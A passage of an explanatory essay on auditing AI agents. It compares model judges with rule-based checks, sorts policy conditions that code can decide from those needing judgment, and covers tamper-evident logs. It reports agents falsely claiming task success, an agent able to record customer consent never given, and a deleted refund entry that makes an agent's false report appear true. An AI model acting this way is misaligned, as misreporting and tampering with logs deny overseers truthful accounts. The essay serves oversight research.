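The judges were more flexible but also more lenient. The most precise one, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful runs. But the experts agreed with only 69.8% of its passes, compared with 83.8% for the rules. For every 100 successful runs, these figures imply roughly the following mistakes:

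| Checker | Good runs rejected | Bad runs passed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 44 | 11 | 55 |
| GPT-4o judge | 17 | 36 | 53 |

Model judges and recomputed checks make almost the same total number of mistakes, so the better checker depends on which kind of mistake matters more to the user. Passing a bad run is the worse mistake for a shop that uses the verdict to release payments. A researcher who wants to know what agents can do may care more about the 44 good runs that the rules reject.

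The rules' mistakes also affected rankings. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, the rules gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than one based on GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher (42.3% to 33.3%). The experts weren't perfect either, since a second expert who reviewed the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

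This result differs from the desktop comparison partly because many web tasks ask for an answer in words. A rule that compares strings has to cover every acceptable wording, which is more variation than a rule that reads a spreadsheet cell has to handle. Some web rules checked the state of a page instead, but those can also be wrong if the agent finds a different listing that meets the request. The study's figures combine the mistakes of both kinds of rule.

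Later work supports the warning about rankings. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes an analysis by Huang, who found that most close rankings on AgentRewardBench and two other benchmarks were too uncertain to settle, and that using labels from a different source could change which agent came first.

### Mistakes caused by what the judge sees

A judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its input, however good the model is. *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build and repair data systems, shows how large the effect can be. Its rules run the agent's work against a live database and compare the results row by row. Two model judges, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the same work as text without running it. The rules gave Claude Opus 4.8 scores of 22.2 out of 100 for its process and 52.1 for its product, while the judges gave it 75 to 76 for process and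 90 to 91 for product. The comparison treats the rules as correct, so any mistakes in the rules count against the judges.

Missing evidence is especially harmful when the judge relies on the agent's own account instead. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. In another task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim in its verdict.

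The effect of an agent's claims on model judges varies by setting. Advani found that confident closing messages raised judges' scores for customer-service agents. Li randomized whether judges saw a coding agent's final message and found that showing it didn't measurably increase the number of failed patches they accepted, possibly because they also had the patch itself, which is better evidence than a conversation transcript.

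Giving a model judge more input doesn't always help. In a test by Lù and colleagues, a judge based on GPT-4o mini was correct on 64.5% of the runs it passed when it saw a screenshot of the final page. When it also saw a text description of the page's structure, the figure fell to 62.1%.

The judge's instructions matter too. Mohammadi showed the 14B judge every step but told it to flag a run only if the reply gave a reason to. On faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when the judge was told to check each step. The judge had the evidence in both cases but used less of it under the first instruction.

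*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain model judge with a grader that combines fixed rules and a model. The plain judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the combined grader found, and 13% of the failures to recover from technical errors. The paper used the combined grader's findings as the standard, so the plain judge got no credit for problems that only it noticed. The 44% therefore measures disagreement with a stricter grader and may differ from the true rate of misses.

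### Verdicts that change

Unlike a fixed check, a model judge may change its verdict on the same record, even at temperature zero. Mohammadi ran the 14B judges in August and again in October with the same prompts, model weights and random seed. The only change was a newer version of Ollama, the software that runs the model.

In October, the judge that saw only the reply repeated its August verdict on 289 of the 400 runs. Its false alarms on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. The October test also used a slightly different output format, but in a separate comparison the format alone changed no verdicts. The step-by-step judge repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts, although its written explanation changed every time.

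The difference suggests that a judge is least stable when it has little evidence, but one model on one set of tasks can't establish that. An auditor who uses a judge should save the original verdict and record the software version as well as the model.

A majority vote can reduce random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes almost every time. Mohammadi's majority vote over three verdicts took about three times as long as a single verdict and was no more accurate. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge didn't flag the run in any of its three verdicts.

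### Mistakes that several judges share

A developer might hope to correct one model's blind spots by adding a judge from another company. How much this helps depends on whether the two judges make mistakes on the same runs. Suppose that each judge misses a share m of the bad runs, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

If two judges each miss 20% of faulty runs and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. If they always miss the same runs, the second judge catches nothing extra and the figure stays at 20%.

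The web-task results show that judges based on different models can share a bias toward passing runs. The 12 judges in *AgentRewardBench* used five models from four developers, and all of them passed more runs than the experts did. The published figures imply that the strictest judge passed about 6% more and the most lenient about 57% more. These results don't give the correlation ρ, because two lenient judges could still pass different bad runs.

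In *DataClawEval*, the two judges from different developers gave process scores within about a point of each other, more than 50 points above the rule-based score. Their similar training may have contributed, but neither judge could run the code, and a third judge with the same limitation might well have made the same mistake. Giving one judge access to the database would probably have helped more than adding a third.

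A judge might also favor an agent based on its own model. Ye and colleagues tested this in tasks where Claude Opus 4.6 acted as both the simulated user and the judge. When they replaced it in both roles with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Claude agent still ranked first. Its lead was 2.6 points with Claude as judge, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini. The results show no sign of favoritism, but the test covered only 38 tasks and three agents.

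### Judging a newer version of the agent

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. They may assume that the judge's mistakes cancel out because the same judge scores both versions. Li tested this assumption on 20 pairs of coding agents, using 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges read the patches, and Li compared their verdicts with the software test results.

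The judges' mistakes often didn't cancel out. In 32 of the 60 comparisons (20 pairs of versions, each scored by three judges), Li detected a difference in the judge's error rates between the two versions that affected the result. In eight comparisons, the judge's scores indicated an improvement that the test results couldn't establish.

Measuring the judge's errors on the old version and correcting for them can make the comparison worse. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and b the share of failed runs that it passes. The judge's reported success rate q is then

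q = a·p + b·(1 − p)

and the correction solves this equation for p:

p = (q − b) ÷ (a − b)

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and its judge passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The judge then passes 62% of all runs, and the formula correctly converts this to 60%. Now suppose the new version also succeeds 60% of the time, but its failures look more convincing, so the judge passes 30% of them. The judge now passes 66% of all runs, and the formula, using the old error rates, gives almost 66% as the true rate. The correction therefore increases a false gain of four points to nearly six.

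Li found a larger effect in the real data, where correcting with the old version's error rates raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents in production, recommends correcting reported quality with the judge's measured miss rate. Li's result suggests repeating that measurement for each new version of the agent.

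Li also found that judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents, and later found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent on the same tasks. Better agents may make more plausible mistakes. They are also more likely to write correct patches that the benchmark's flawed tests reject, and the judge would be right to accept those. Li's planned human review of the patches could distinguish between these explanations, but it hasn't taken place yet.

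### Putting a limit on false alarms

A developer who can't remove a judge's mistakes may still be able to limit the share of successful runs it flags. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. It works with any judge that gives a score after each step, and it requires past runs with known outcomes.

1. Divide the past runs at random into two groups.
2. Use the first group to estimate a ratio M for each step t. It compares how often failed and successful runs produce the scores seen so far:

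   Mₜ = p(scores up to step t, if the run fails) ÷ p(scores up to step t, if the run succeeds)

3. For each successful run in the second group, record the highest value that M reached.
4. Use these highest values to set a threshold c, and flag a new run as soon as its M exceeds c.

The third step uses the highest value because the method tests after every step of a run, and each test could raise a false alarm. If the highest value is below the threshold, all the others are too.

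The size of the second group determines how strict the limit can be. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that the method will flag at most 5% of successful runs. If more than 5% of such runs would exceed some threshold, the chance that 59 independent runs all stay below it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. So if the second group has 59 successful runs, the developer can use the highest value among them as the threshold. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never flags anything. In general, for a false-alarm limit α and a risk δ that the limit fails, the number of successful runs must be at least

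n = log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

In tests on mathematics and question answering, Sadhuka and colleagues found that the method worked well with a few hundred labeled runs. On one set of questions, with the limit set at 40%, it flagged 78% of the failed runs and 31% of the successful ones. A simple cutoff on the judge's original scores flagged 84% of the failures but also 60% of the successes. The method made better use of the scores, but few companies would accept a false-alarm rate of even 31%.

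The guarantee assumes that future successful runs resemble the successful runs in the labeled set. A new version of the agent can break this assumption, as Li's comparisons suggest, and so can a change to the judge's software like the one Mohammadi tested. The developer would then need new labels. The method also limits only false alarms. The developer can limit misses instead by swapping the roles of successful and failed runs.

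If a fault leaves the judge's input unchanged, the scores for the faulty run and its clean original follow the same pattern, so any threshold will flag both equally often. *E-valuator* is more useful when a judge's scores contain real information but the judge's own cutoff is unreliable.

### How far the results apply to current models

The error rates above are weak evidence about the best judges in late 2026. The judges in *AgentRewardBench* used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Mohammadi's used two small models from 2024. A current frontier model would probably catch more of the invented promises and be less likely to accept a product from the wrong row if it could see the page. The *DataClawEval* judges are more recent and still gave scores far above the rule-based scores, but they had to judge database work without running it.

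Missing evidence limits any model judge. No judge can tell that an agent skipped an eligibility check if the reply is the same either way, and no judge can read a spreadsheet cell that no screenshot shows. A judge with tools to open the file or query the database could overcome these limits, but neither the desktop study nor *DataClawEval* tested one.

The fixed checks' error rates may not carry over either. They depend on who wrote the rules, how thoroughly the rules were tested, which tasks were left out and which agent is being checked. A more capable agent may find more valid solutions that the rules don't anticipate, which would increase false alarms. If Li's explanation about more convincing mistakes is right, a judge would also miss more of that agent's failures. A comparison made with last year's agents could therefore be out of date for both kinds of checker.

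## Which questions can a fixed check settle?

In the refund example, the program could determine whether the agent broke the $150 daily cap, but not whether a complaint was reasonable. Whether the agent broke the cap is a decidable predicate, a single condition that a fixed procedure can settle from recorded facts without interpretation. Reasonableness is a judgment predicate because the answer depends on interpretation, degree or value. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. Adding up two million payments is tedious but decidable, and whether "get lost" is a rude reply to a customer is a matter of judgment even though nobody would hesitate to answer.

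### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a similar line between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required. Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply. Rules are therefore more attractive when an agent pays thousands of refunds, since the shop writes a rule once and can then apply it to every refund at almost no cost.

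Rules need some interpretation too. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) uses the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges "open texture" and argues that whoever decides such a case makes a choice. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that even the plain cases could be doubtful. Schauer (2008) recounts in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller imagined a memorial made from a truck in perfect working order, and argued that nobody could tell whether the ban covered it without asking what the ban was for.

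A fixed check settles a question only relative to the recorded facts, and some of those facts may depend on an earlier judgment. For example, a program at a park gate could check a field called "vehicle" and get an exact answer every time, but somebody has to decide what to enter in that field for a toy car.

Computer scientists use "decidable" more strictly, to mean that an algorithm exists that gives the right answer for every possible input. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a language model can produce any text at all, an error-free filter on its output exists only when the policy is decidable in this sense. Policies about what a program will do when it runs are generally undecidable. An auditor can often avoid this problem by waiting until the program has run. No algorithm can determine for every possible script whether it will ever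 delete a customer's file, but a complete log shows whether a particular script did. Judgment predicates are instead hard because nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely enough for an algorithm to compute it.

### What code can and cannot check

| Question | Can a fixed check settle it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Balance: does the pool hold $300? | Yes | The sum of the recorded payments |
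| Limit: did any customer receive more than $150 in one day? | Yes | A total for each customer |
| Deadline: did the reply go out within 30 days? | Yes | Two timestamps |
| Permission: could this account open the file at that moment? | Yes | The permissions just before the action |
| Required order: did the identity check come before the refund? | Yes | The positions of two events in the log |
| File contents: does the second cell contain "beta"? | Yes | The saved file |
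| Materiality: was the conflict of interest important enough to matter? | No | How much weight to give it |
| Adequacy: did the disclosure explain the risk well enough? | No | What a reader needs to know |
| Intent: did the agent leave out a refund in order to deceive? | Rarely | Why the agent acted |
| Tone: was the reply polite? | No | How a reader would take it |
| Quality of advice: was this loan a good choice for the customer? | No | The customer's aims and circumstances |
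| Did the hospital answer a request for records as soon as feasible, and within 30 days? | Partly | Timestamps for the 30 days, judgment for "feasible" |
| Did the hospital send health data only for treatment by the patient's doctor, or with consent? | Partly | Recorded roles and consents, and judgment about what counts as treatment |

Each "yes" assumes that the log has the necessary fields and that the rule's author has settled terms such as "one day".

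A fixed check can rarely settle intent, but a log can sometimes rule out a claimed purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) sets out a test for rules that allow an action only for a certain purpose. The auditor works out everything that someone planning solely for that purpose might do, then compares it with the log. If none of those actions could have produced the log, the person broke the rule. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the same actions may also serve another purpose. For example, a nurse who opens a patient's file out of curiosity leaves the same log entry as one who opens it to treat the patient.

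### Taking a mixed rule apart

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Materiality is a judgment, while the deadline is arithmetic. Suppose the firm keeps a numbered register of conflicts, and each disclosure cites the number of the conflict it is about. For every conflict c in the register, the rule then requires

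material(c) → there is a disclosure d such that cites(d, c) and days(c, d) ≤ 3

where days(c, d) counts the business days from the register entry to the disclosure. A program can settle everything to the right of the arrow using the register, the disclosures and a calendar of public holidays.

Say the firm registers three conflicts on a Thursday and there are no holidays. It discloses conflict A the following Tuesday and conflict B on Wednesday, and it never discloses conflict C.

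| Conflict | Business days taken | Verdict without judging materiality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | The firm complied |
| B | 4 | The firm broke the rule if B is material |
| C | No disclosure | The firm broke the rule if C is material |

Nobody has to decide whether conflict A is material, because the firm met the deadline either way. If a firm disclosed nearly all its conflicts on time, very few would need a judgment about materiality. But the program can't find a conflict that nobody registered, and it doesn't check whether a disclosure is worded clearly enough.

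Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, developed a general version of this procedure for privacy rules. The two hospital examples in the table above are theirs. Their program marks each condition as true, false or unknown, and treats conditions that need a person's judgment as unknown. It then simplifies the rule. If S is a judgment predicate, the simplification works like this:

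- true and S becomes S
- false and S becomes false
- true or S becomes true
- false or S becomes S

The program returns the parts of the policy it can't settle as a shorter policy for a person to check. For example, a hospital that replies to the request for records after 40 days breaks the rule regardless of what was feasible. If it replies after 20 days, a person still has to judge whether it could have answered sooner.

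A firm over-claims, in Rhodes's term, when it treats a judgment predicate as decidable. For example, its program might approve every disclosure containing the word "conflict", even though nobody has assessed the disclosures. Under-claiming is the opposite mistake of treating a decidable predicate as a matter of judgment, such as paying for a model call to compare two dates.

### How much of a policy is decidable?

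In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted the requirements in three agent policies by hand and concluded that code could enforce 93 of the 126 (74%).

| Policy | Requirements code could enforce |
|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant (MedAgentBench) | 34 of 57 |

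Simple measures, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before canceling it, were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. The other 33 included rules about tone, rules against inventing information and rules that need common sense. Some were about the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. A program can easily check the order of tool calls, but to check the order of a conversation it would first have to understand the messages.

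Hong and colleagues took two of the policies from benchmarks they chose for their verifiable rules. Only seven of the 80 safety and security benchmarks they reviewed have such rules. A model wrote most of the medical policy for the study. The count also includes requirements that code can enforce only by changing how the agent works, for example by replacing the agent's own message with a fixed template. Such changes help with future runs but not with an old log in which the agent wrote freely. The team considers its figure a lower bound because other techniques might enforce more requirements.

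The share is much lower for a law written for people. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has 84 clauses on sending information. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every condition in only 17 of them, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the other 43, about half, people would have to settle more than a fifth of the conditions.

### Asking models to sort the conditions

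In both studies, researchers decided in advance which conditions code could check. A bank or an insurer may have thousands of requirements that somebody else wrote, so it might prefer to have a model sort them. Rhodes, who works at the company Confidential Core AI, tested whether models can do this. The study used 832 predicates from six sources:

- 175 from the EU AI Act
- 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States
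- 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent
- 328 made up for the study, with known answers
- 120 from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can verify
- 80 from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions where grading an answer takes judgment

Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labeled every predicate as "decidable" or "judgment", with no "unsure" option. Repeated tests with different instructions and wordings brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

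It measures agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two models agree on a share pₒ of the predicates, and would agree on a share pₑ by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Of the 231 predicates from the EU AI Act and FINRA, GPT-4o labeled 41 decidable and Llama labeled 145 decidable, with 39 in common. Both labeled another 84 as judgment predicates, so their labels matched on 123 of the 231, or 53%. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have matched on about 42%. Kappa is therefore (0.53 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42), or about 0.20.

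On the clear cases from IFEval and MT-Bench, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of models. On the regulatory text, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the EU AI Act predicates and 52% of the FINRA predicates.

The models differed mainly in how readily they called a predicate decidable. Llama accepted nearly everything that GPT-4o did, plus about 100 more, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the models chose unrelated sets. Rhodes notes that most pairs of models agreed about as much as they could have, given how often each model used each label.

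Rhodes argues that the disagreement is more than reasonable doubt about hard cases, partly because some models changed their labels when a fixed template reworded the text without changing its meaning. This evidence supports the argument for two of the four models. GPT-4o changed 44% of its labels on disputed predicates and 7% on clear ones, and Opus changed 33% and 5%. But Sonnet's labels were about equally stable on both, and Llama changed fewer labels on disputed predicates than on clear ones.

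### Where all four models over-claimed

A firm may not be able to solve this by picking the most cautious model, because the models' ranking changed between the regulatory text and the credit agent's rules.

| Model | Judgment predicates called decidable, regulatory text | Judgment predicates called decidable, credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
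| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 46% |

Of the four models, GPT-4o over-claimed least often on the regulatory text and most often on the credit agent's rules. All four over-claimed more often on the agent's rules, perhaps because those rules mention database fields and so sound mechanical. A fifth, small model trained to reason before answering labeled 92% of the agent's judgment predicates as decidable.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The credit agent had only 24 judgment predicates, so Llama's rise from 37% to 46% could easily be chance. The agent's own rule set marks 20 of the 24 as needing both code and judgment, and Rhodes counts all 20 as judgment. The other four require judgment alone, and GPT-4o called three of them decidable while Opus called one. Most of the over-claiming therefore came from treating mixed rules as if code could settle them entirely. That is still a serious mistake, because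 a check that covers only the deadline in a rule about material conflicts would report a pass for the whole rule.

Over-claiming is hard to notice because the system keeps producing normal-looking verdicts. Suppose a firm's policy says that a disclosure must be adequate, and a model labels this decidable. Somebody then writes a check that passes any disclosure longer than 200 words. The records now show a pass for every long disclosure, in the same format as the correct passes for deadlines. Many firms plan to send difficult cases to a person or a stronger model, but these disclosures won't be sent because the system has already classed them as easy. Under-claiming is easier to find because unnecessary model calls show up on the bill.

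### The consent field

One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set the field customer_consent_logged to "true" without the customer's explicit consent. A program can't check this rule just by reading the field, because the agent writes the field itself and the value shows only what the agent claimed. If the agent records consent that the customer never gave, the program finds "true" and reports that the agent complied.

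The program needs other evidence of consent. The customer's messages may contain it, but deciding whether "sounds fine, I guess" is explicit consent takes judgment. The bank could instead have its own software show the customer a form and record the click in a field that the agent can't write to. Hong and colleagues recommend a similar confirmation step, run by fixed code instead of the agent. The program could then check that each "true" follows a recorded click by the same customer. Deciding whether the customer understood the form would still take judgment.

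### COVER, gate by gate

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate then verify", which doesn't rely on models' labels alone. It tests the check that somebody would use in place of the judge. Each predicate goes through these steps:

1. **Nomination.** Several models label the predicate. COVER starts with those that every model calls decidable, and can try others later if the budget allows.
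2. **Writing the check.** A model turns the predicate into a few named values, such as the time of a disclosure, and a rule for comparing them. When the check runs, a model reads the values from the record and code applies the rule.
3. **Structure gate.** COVER rejects a check that simply returns one of its values. A check for adequacy that consists of a value called "disclosure_adequate" would leave the whole judgment to the model that fills it in.
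4. **Groundedness gate.** Enough of the values must come from attested fields, which infrastructure writes and the agent can't. COVER refuses the consent rule for this reason.
5. **Sensitivity gate.** Changing one of the values must change the verdict on at least one record. This removes checks that always give the same answer.
6. **Invariance gate.** A program rewords the records using fixed templates, and the verdict must stay the same on a set share of them. Code always gives the same answer for the same values, so this gate mainly tests the model that reads them.

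A predicate that fails any gate stays with the judge. So does one whose check crashes or needs a field that the record lacks.

Rhodes tried COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates, of which 49 (67.1%) were decidable. When the invariance gate required the same verdict on only half the reworded records, 66.7% of the admitted predicates were decidable, no better than choosing at random. Requiring the same verdict on all the reworded records raised that share to 85.0%.

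| Method | Predicates given to code | Of these, judgment predicates | Precision | Judge calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models say "decidable" | 41 | 7 | 82.9% | 56.2% |
| COVER's gates | 20 | 3 | 85.0% | 27.4% |

COVER was slightly more precise than trusting a unanimous vote, but it removed only half as many judge calls, so it missed Rhodes's target of better precision with about the same savings. With 20 predicates, the 95% interval for its precision is roughly 64% to 95%, so it may barely improve on the base rate. The gates rejected five of the seven judgment predicates that all four models had wrongly accepted. A bank that cares more about missed violations than about the cost of model calls might therefore prefer COVER.

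The gates can't detect a check that tests only part of its predicate. One of the credit agent's obligations had three clauses, and the check covered one. That check could pass every gate while the agent violated the other two. A person would have to compare the check with the original rule to find the omission.

### Why agreement with a judge did not help

Before designing these gates, Rhodes tried a simpler test. A program ran each check on a set of cases and compared the check's verdicts with those of a reference judge, which was also a language model. If the verdicts always agreed, the predicate counted as decidable.

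Of 173 predicates from the EU AI Act, 43 passed the test, and 79.1% of those were decidable. However, for 16 of the 43, the reference judge gave the same verdict on every case, so a check could match it by always returning that verdict. All 16 were decidable, which raised the overall rate. Among the other 27, only 66.7% were decidable, compared with a base rate of 62.2%, so the test barely helped.

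The checks that agreed most with the judge on one set of cases also agreed most with it on new cases, with agreement rates rising from 29.6% in the lowest group to 76.7% in the highest. The share of decidable predicates showed no such steady rise.

A fixed check can agree with a model judge without settling the question. If the judge tends to rate long disclosures as adequate, a program that counts words will often return the same verdicts. This agreement shows that code can predict the judge's verdicts, but adequacy depends on the disclosure's content. A judge from another developer may have the same tendency, since different models can share mistakes.

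Rhodes also tested whether a model's consistency with itself could identify decidable predicates. For 20 predicates, a model read each value five times. Consistency did no better than chance, because the model was just as consistent on predicates that require judgment. For example, one check depended on whether the agent had given advice about restructuring a debt, which takes judgment, but the model read it the same way every time.

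### How strong the evidence is

Rhodes is the only author, and independent researchers have yet to repeat the experiments. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the study includes no frontier model from 2026. The provider has retired the version of Sonnet that produced the labels, so nobody can repeat the test with the same four models. The COVER results come from one credit agent and 36 synthetic records that Rhodes generated.

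The reference labels for the regulatory text came from another language model, which could have made similar mistakes. The kappa figures don't depend on those labels, but the over-claiming rates do. To check, Rhodes had a person sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48. But this time every model leaned toward caution, classifying 45% to 85% of the decidable rules as requiring judgment. Rhodes suggests this is because these were whole rules rather than single conditions. The finding that models disagree about regulatory text is therefore better supported than the finding about which way each one errs.

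### Rewriting a vague rule as a precise one

One reply is that people should write more precisely. Rhodes tested a version of this that made the instructions for sorting the predicates more precise but left the predicates unchanged. The longer instructions added a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples.

With the longer instructions, the share of disputed predicates fell from 65% to 34% on the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA, but stayed at 33% on the credit agent's rules. On the regulatory text, 71 predicates went from disputed to unanimous, but the unanimous label was correct for only 57.7% of them. When the models agreed under the original instructions, they were right 88.8% of the time. Those predicates were easier, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. On the same 71 predicates, a majority vote under the original instructions was right 49.3%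 of the time, so the longer instructions helped a little, but calling all 71 decidable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

In 29 of the 30 wrong labels, the models classified a decidable predicate as a judgment. They had agreed mainly by becoming more cautious, which is safe but wasteful, because a fixed check could have settled those predicates. The result depended heavily on the choice of examples. Accuracy on the newly unanimous predicates rose to 75.9% when Rhodes replaced the original eight examples with eight others that were equally correct.

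Rewriting the rule is more effective because it replaces the original question with one a program can settle. One policy in τ²-bench tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can enforce this perfectly, but it would also block the tools for a customer who writes "I want money back for the hotel I had to book", which is an explicit request.

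In the same way, the refund shop could replace "reasonable complaint" with "the item arrived damaged or more than three days late". The program could then check rule 3 if the shop recorded damage and delivery dates. But under the new rule, the shop would refuse a refund for a birthday cake that arrived a day late, and would have to give one for a scratch that the customer never noticed. Dishonest customers would also know exactly what to claim. Hart says that fixing a rule's meaning beforehand settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark", since the rule's author can't foresee every case.

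A firm can't rewrite a regulator's rule as it can its own policy, but it can adopt a stricter internal rule that guarantees compliance. The firm with the disclosure deadline could disclose every registered conflict within three business days, whether or not it is material. A program could check this without judging materiality, but clients would receive many trivial disclosures and might miss an important one. Amer and colleagues similarly point out that filters that block too much can withhold information people need to recognize a danger.

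Another option is to make a standard more precise over time. Hart gives the example of a legislature that requires a "fair rate" and lets a specialist body define it for each industry after studying the facts. A firm's compliance staff could do the same with materiality. As they set thresholds for common types of conflict, code could decide those cases, and staff would judge the unusual ones individually.

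Little is lost by using a fixed rule when one easily identified fact nearly always matters more than everything else, or when people mainly need a clear line. Hart's example of a clear line is the rule about which side of the road to drive on, where either side would do as long as everyone uses the same one. Similarly, the shop's approval threshold could be $110 instead of $100 without much harm, if the agent and the program use the same figure.

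## Can the log be trusted?

Every recomputed verdict depends on the log, and a log can be wrong in three ways. Somebody may have altered an entry, for example by changing a refund of $120 to $20. An entry may be missing because somebody deleted it or the recorder never wrote it. Or an entry may have been false from the start, such as a record of an approval that no manager gave. A method that catches one may miss the other two, so an auditor has to consider each separately.

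### A hash chain over the refund events

The usual protection against altered entries is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If eₖ is the k-th entry and H is a hash function, its fingerprint is

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

A real hash function such as SHA-256 is too complicated to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one for the refund shop. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the time (with 09:10 as 910) and the dollar amount, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is 0.

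| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10, approval for order A | 7 × 0 + 910 + 0 = 910 | 910 |
| 09:12, refund of $120 on order A | 7 × 910 + 912 + 120 = 7,402 | 402 |
| 09:40, refund of $80 on order B | 7 × 402 + 940 + 80 = 3,834 | 834 |

Suppose somebody changes the $120 refund to $20. The customer's total for the day drops from $200 to $100, which hides the breach of the $150 cap. But the second entry's fingerprint should now be 302, and the log still contains 402, so a program that recomputes the chain finds the edit. If the editor also changes 402 to 302, the third fingerprint should be 134, but the log still contains 834, so the program finds a mismatch there.

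With the toy function, it is easy to find a second entry with the same fingerprint. A refund of $119 at 09:13, for example, also gives 402. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, but an editor who can rewrite the whole log doesn't need to. They can recompute every fingerprint from the changed entry onward in a fraction of a second, and the new chain is as valid as the old one. To detect the change, the auditor needs a copy of the original last fingerprint, 834, stored where the editor couldn't reach it.

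### Deleting the $80 refund

Suppose somebody deletes the 09:40 refund. It was the last entry, so the other two fingerprints are still correct and the shortened chain passes. If the shop also keeps an end marker beside the log, such as "3 entries, last fingerprint 834", that person can change the marker to "2 entries, last fingerprint 402". If there had been later entries, that person would also have had to recompute those entries' fingerprints.

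| Check | Original log | Log without the $80 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Valid | Valid |
| Pool | $300 | $380 |
| Customer's refunds that day | $200 | $120 |
| Agent's report of one refund and $380 left | False | Appears true |
| Rule 1, approval above $100 | Met | Met |
| Rule 2, daily cap of $150 | Broken | Appears met |

The replay program works correctly in both columns. Anyone who repeats the calculation from the shortened log will also get $380, so repeating it doesn't show that anything is missing.

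*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* measured this weakness on logs from twelve scripted runs of a simulated environment. The researchers deleted, duplicated, swapped and modified entries, and cut off the ends of logs. With the original end marker stored separately, the checker rejected all 1,332 corrupted logs. Without that marker, it accepted all 144 logs that were missing only their final entries. The researchers also changed some of the recorded metadata and recomputed the hashes. All 12 altered versions passed the checks inside the log, but comparison with the original markers exposed them. The paper warns that an editable end marker stored with the log authenticates nothing, because an attacker can rewrite both.

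Qu and Chen (2026) state a similar limit in *CLQT*, a benchmark for agents that manage investment portfolios. The benchmark hashes what the agent saw and decided in each round, and includes each hash in the next one. A careless edit breaks the chain at the first altered record, but Qu and Chen say the chain doesn't protect against somebody who replaces the whole store and recomputes it. Every run in their study passed the check, which rules out accidental damage and careless edits but not a complete rewrite.

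Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. A signature would stop an outsider who broke into the shop's storage from making a convincing replacement log. But if the shop holds the key, it can delete the refund and sign the shorter log, so a customer who suspects the shop needs evidence that the shop doesn't control.

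### Comparing the log with the payment processor's record

The shop's payment processor sent the money and kept its own record. Comparing the two is called reconciliation.

| Refund | Shop's log | Processor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Order A | $120 | $120 |
| Order B | No entry | $80 |
| Total | $120 | $200 |

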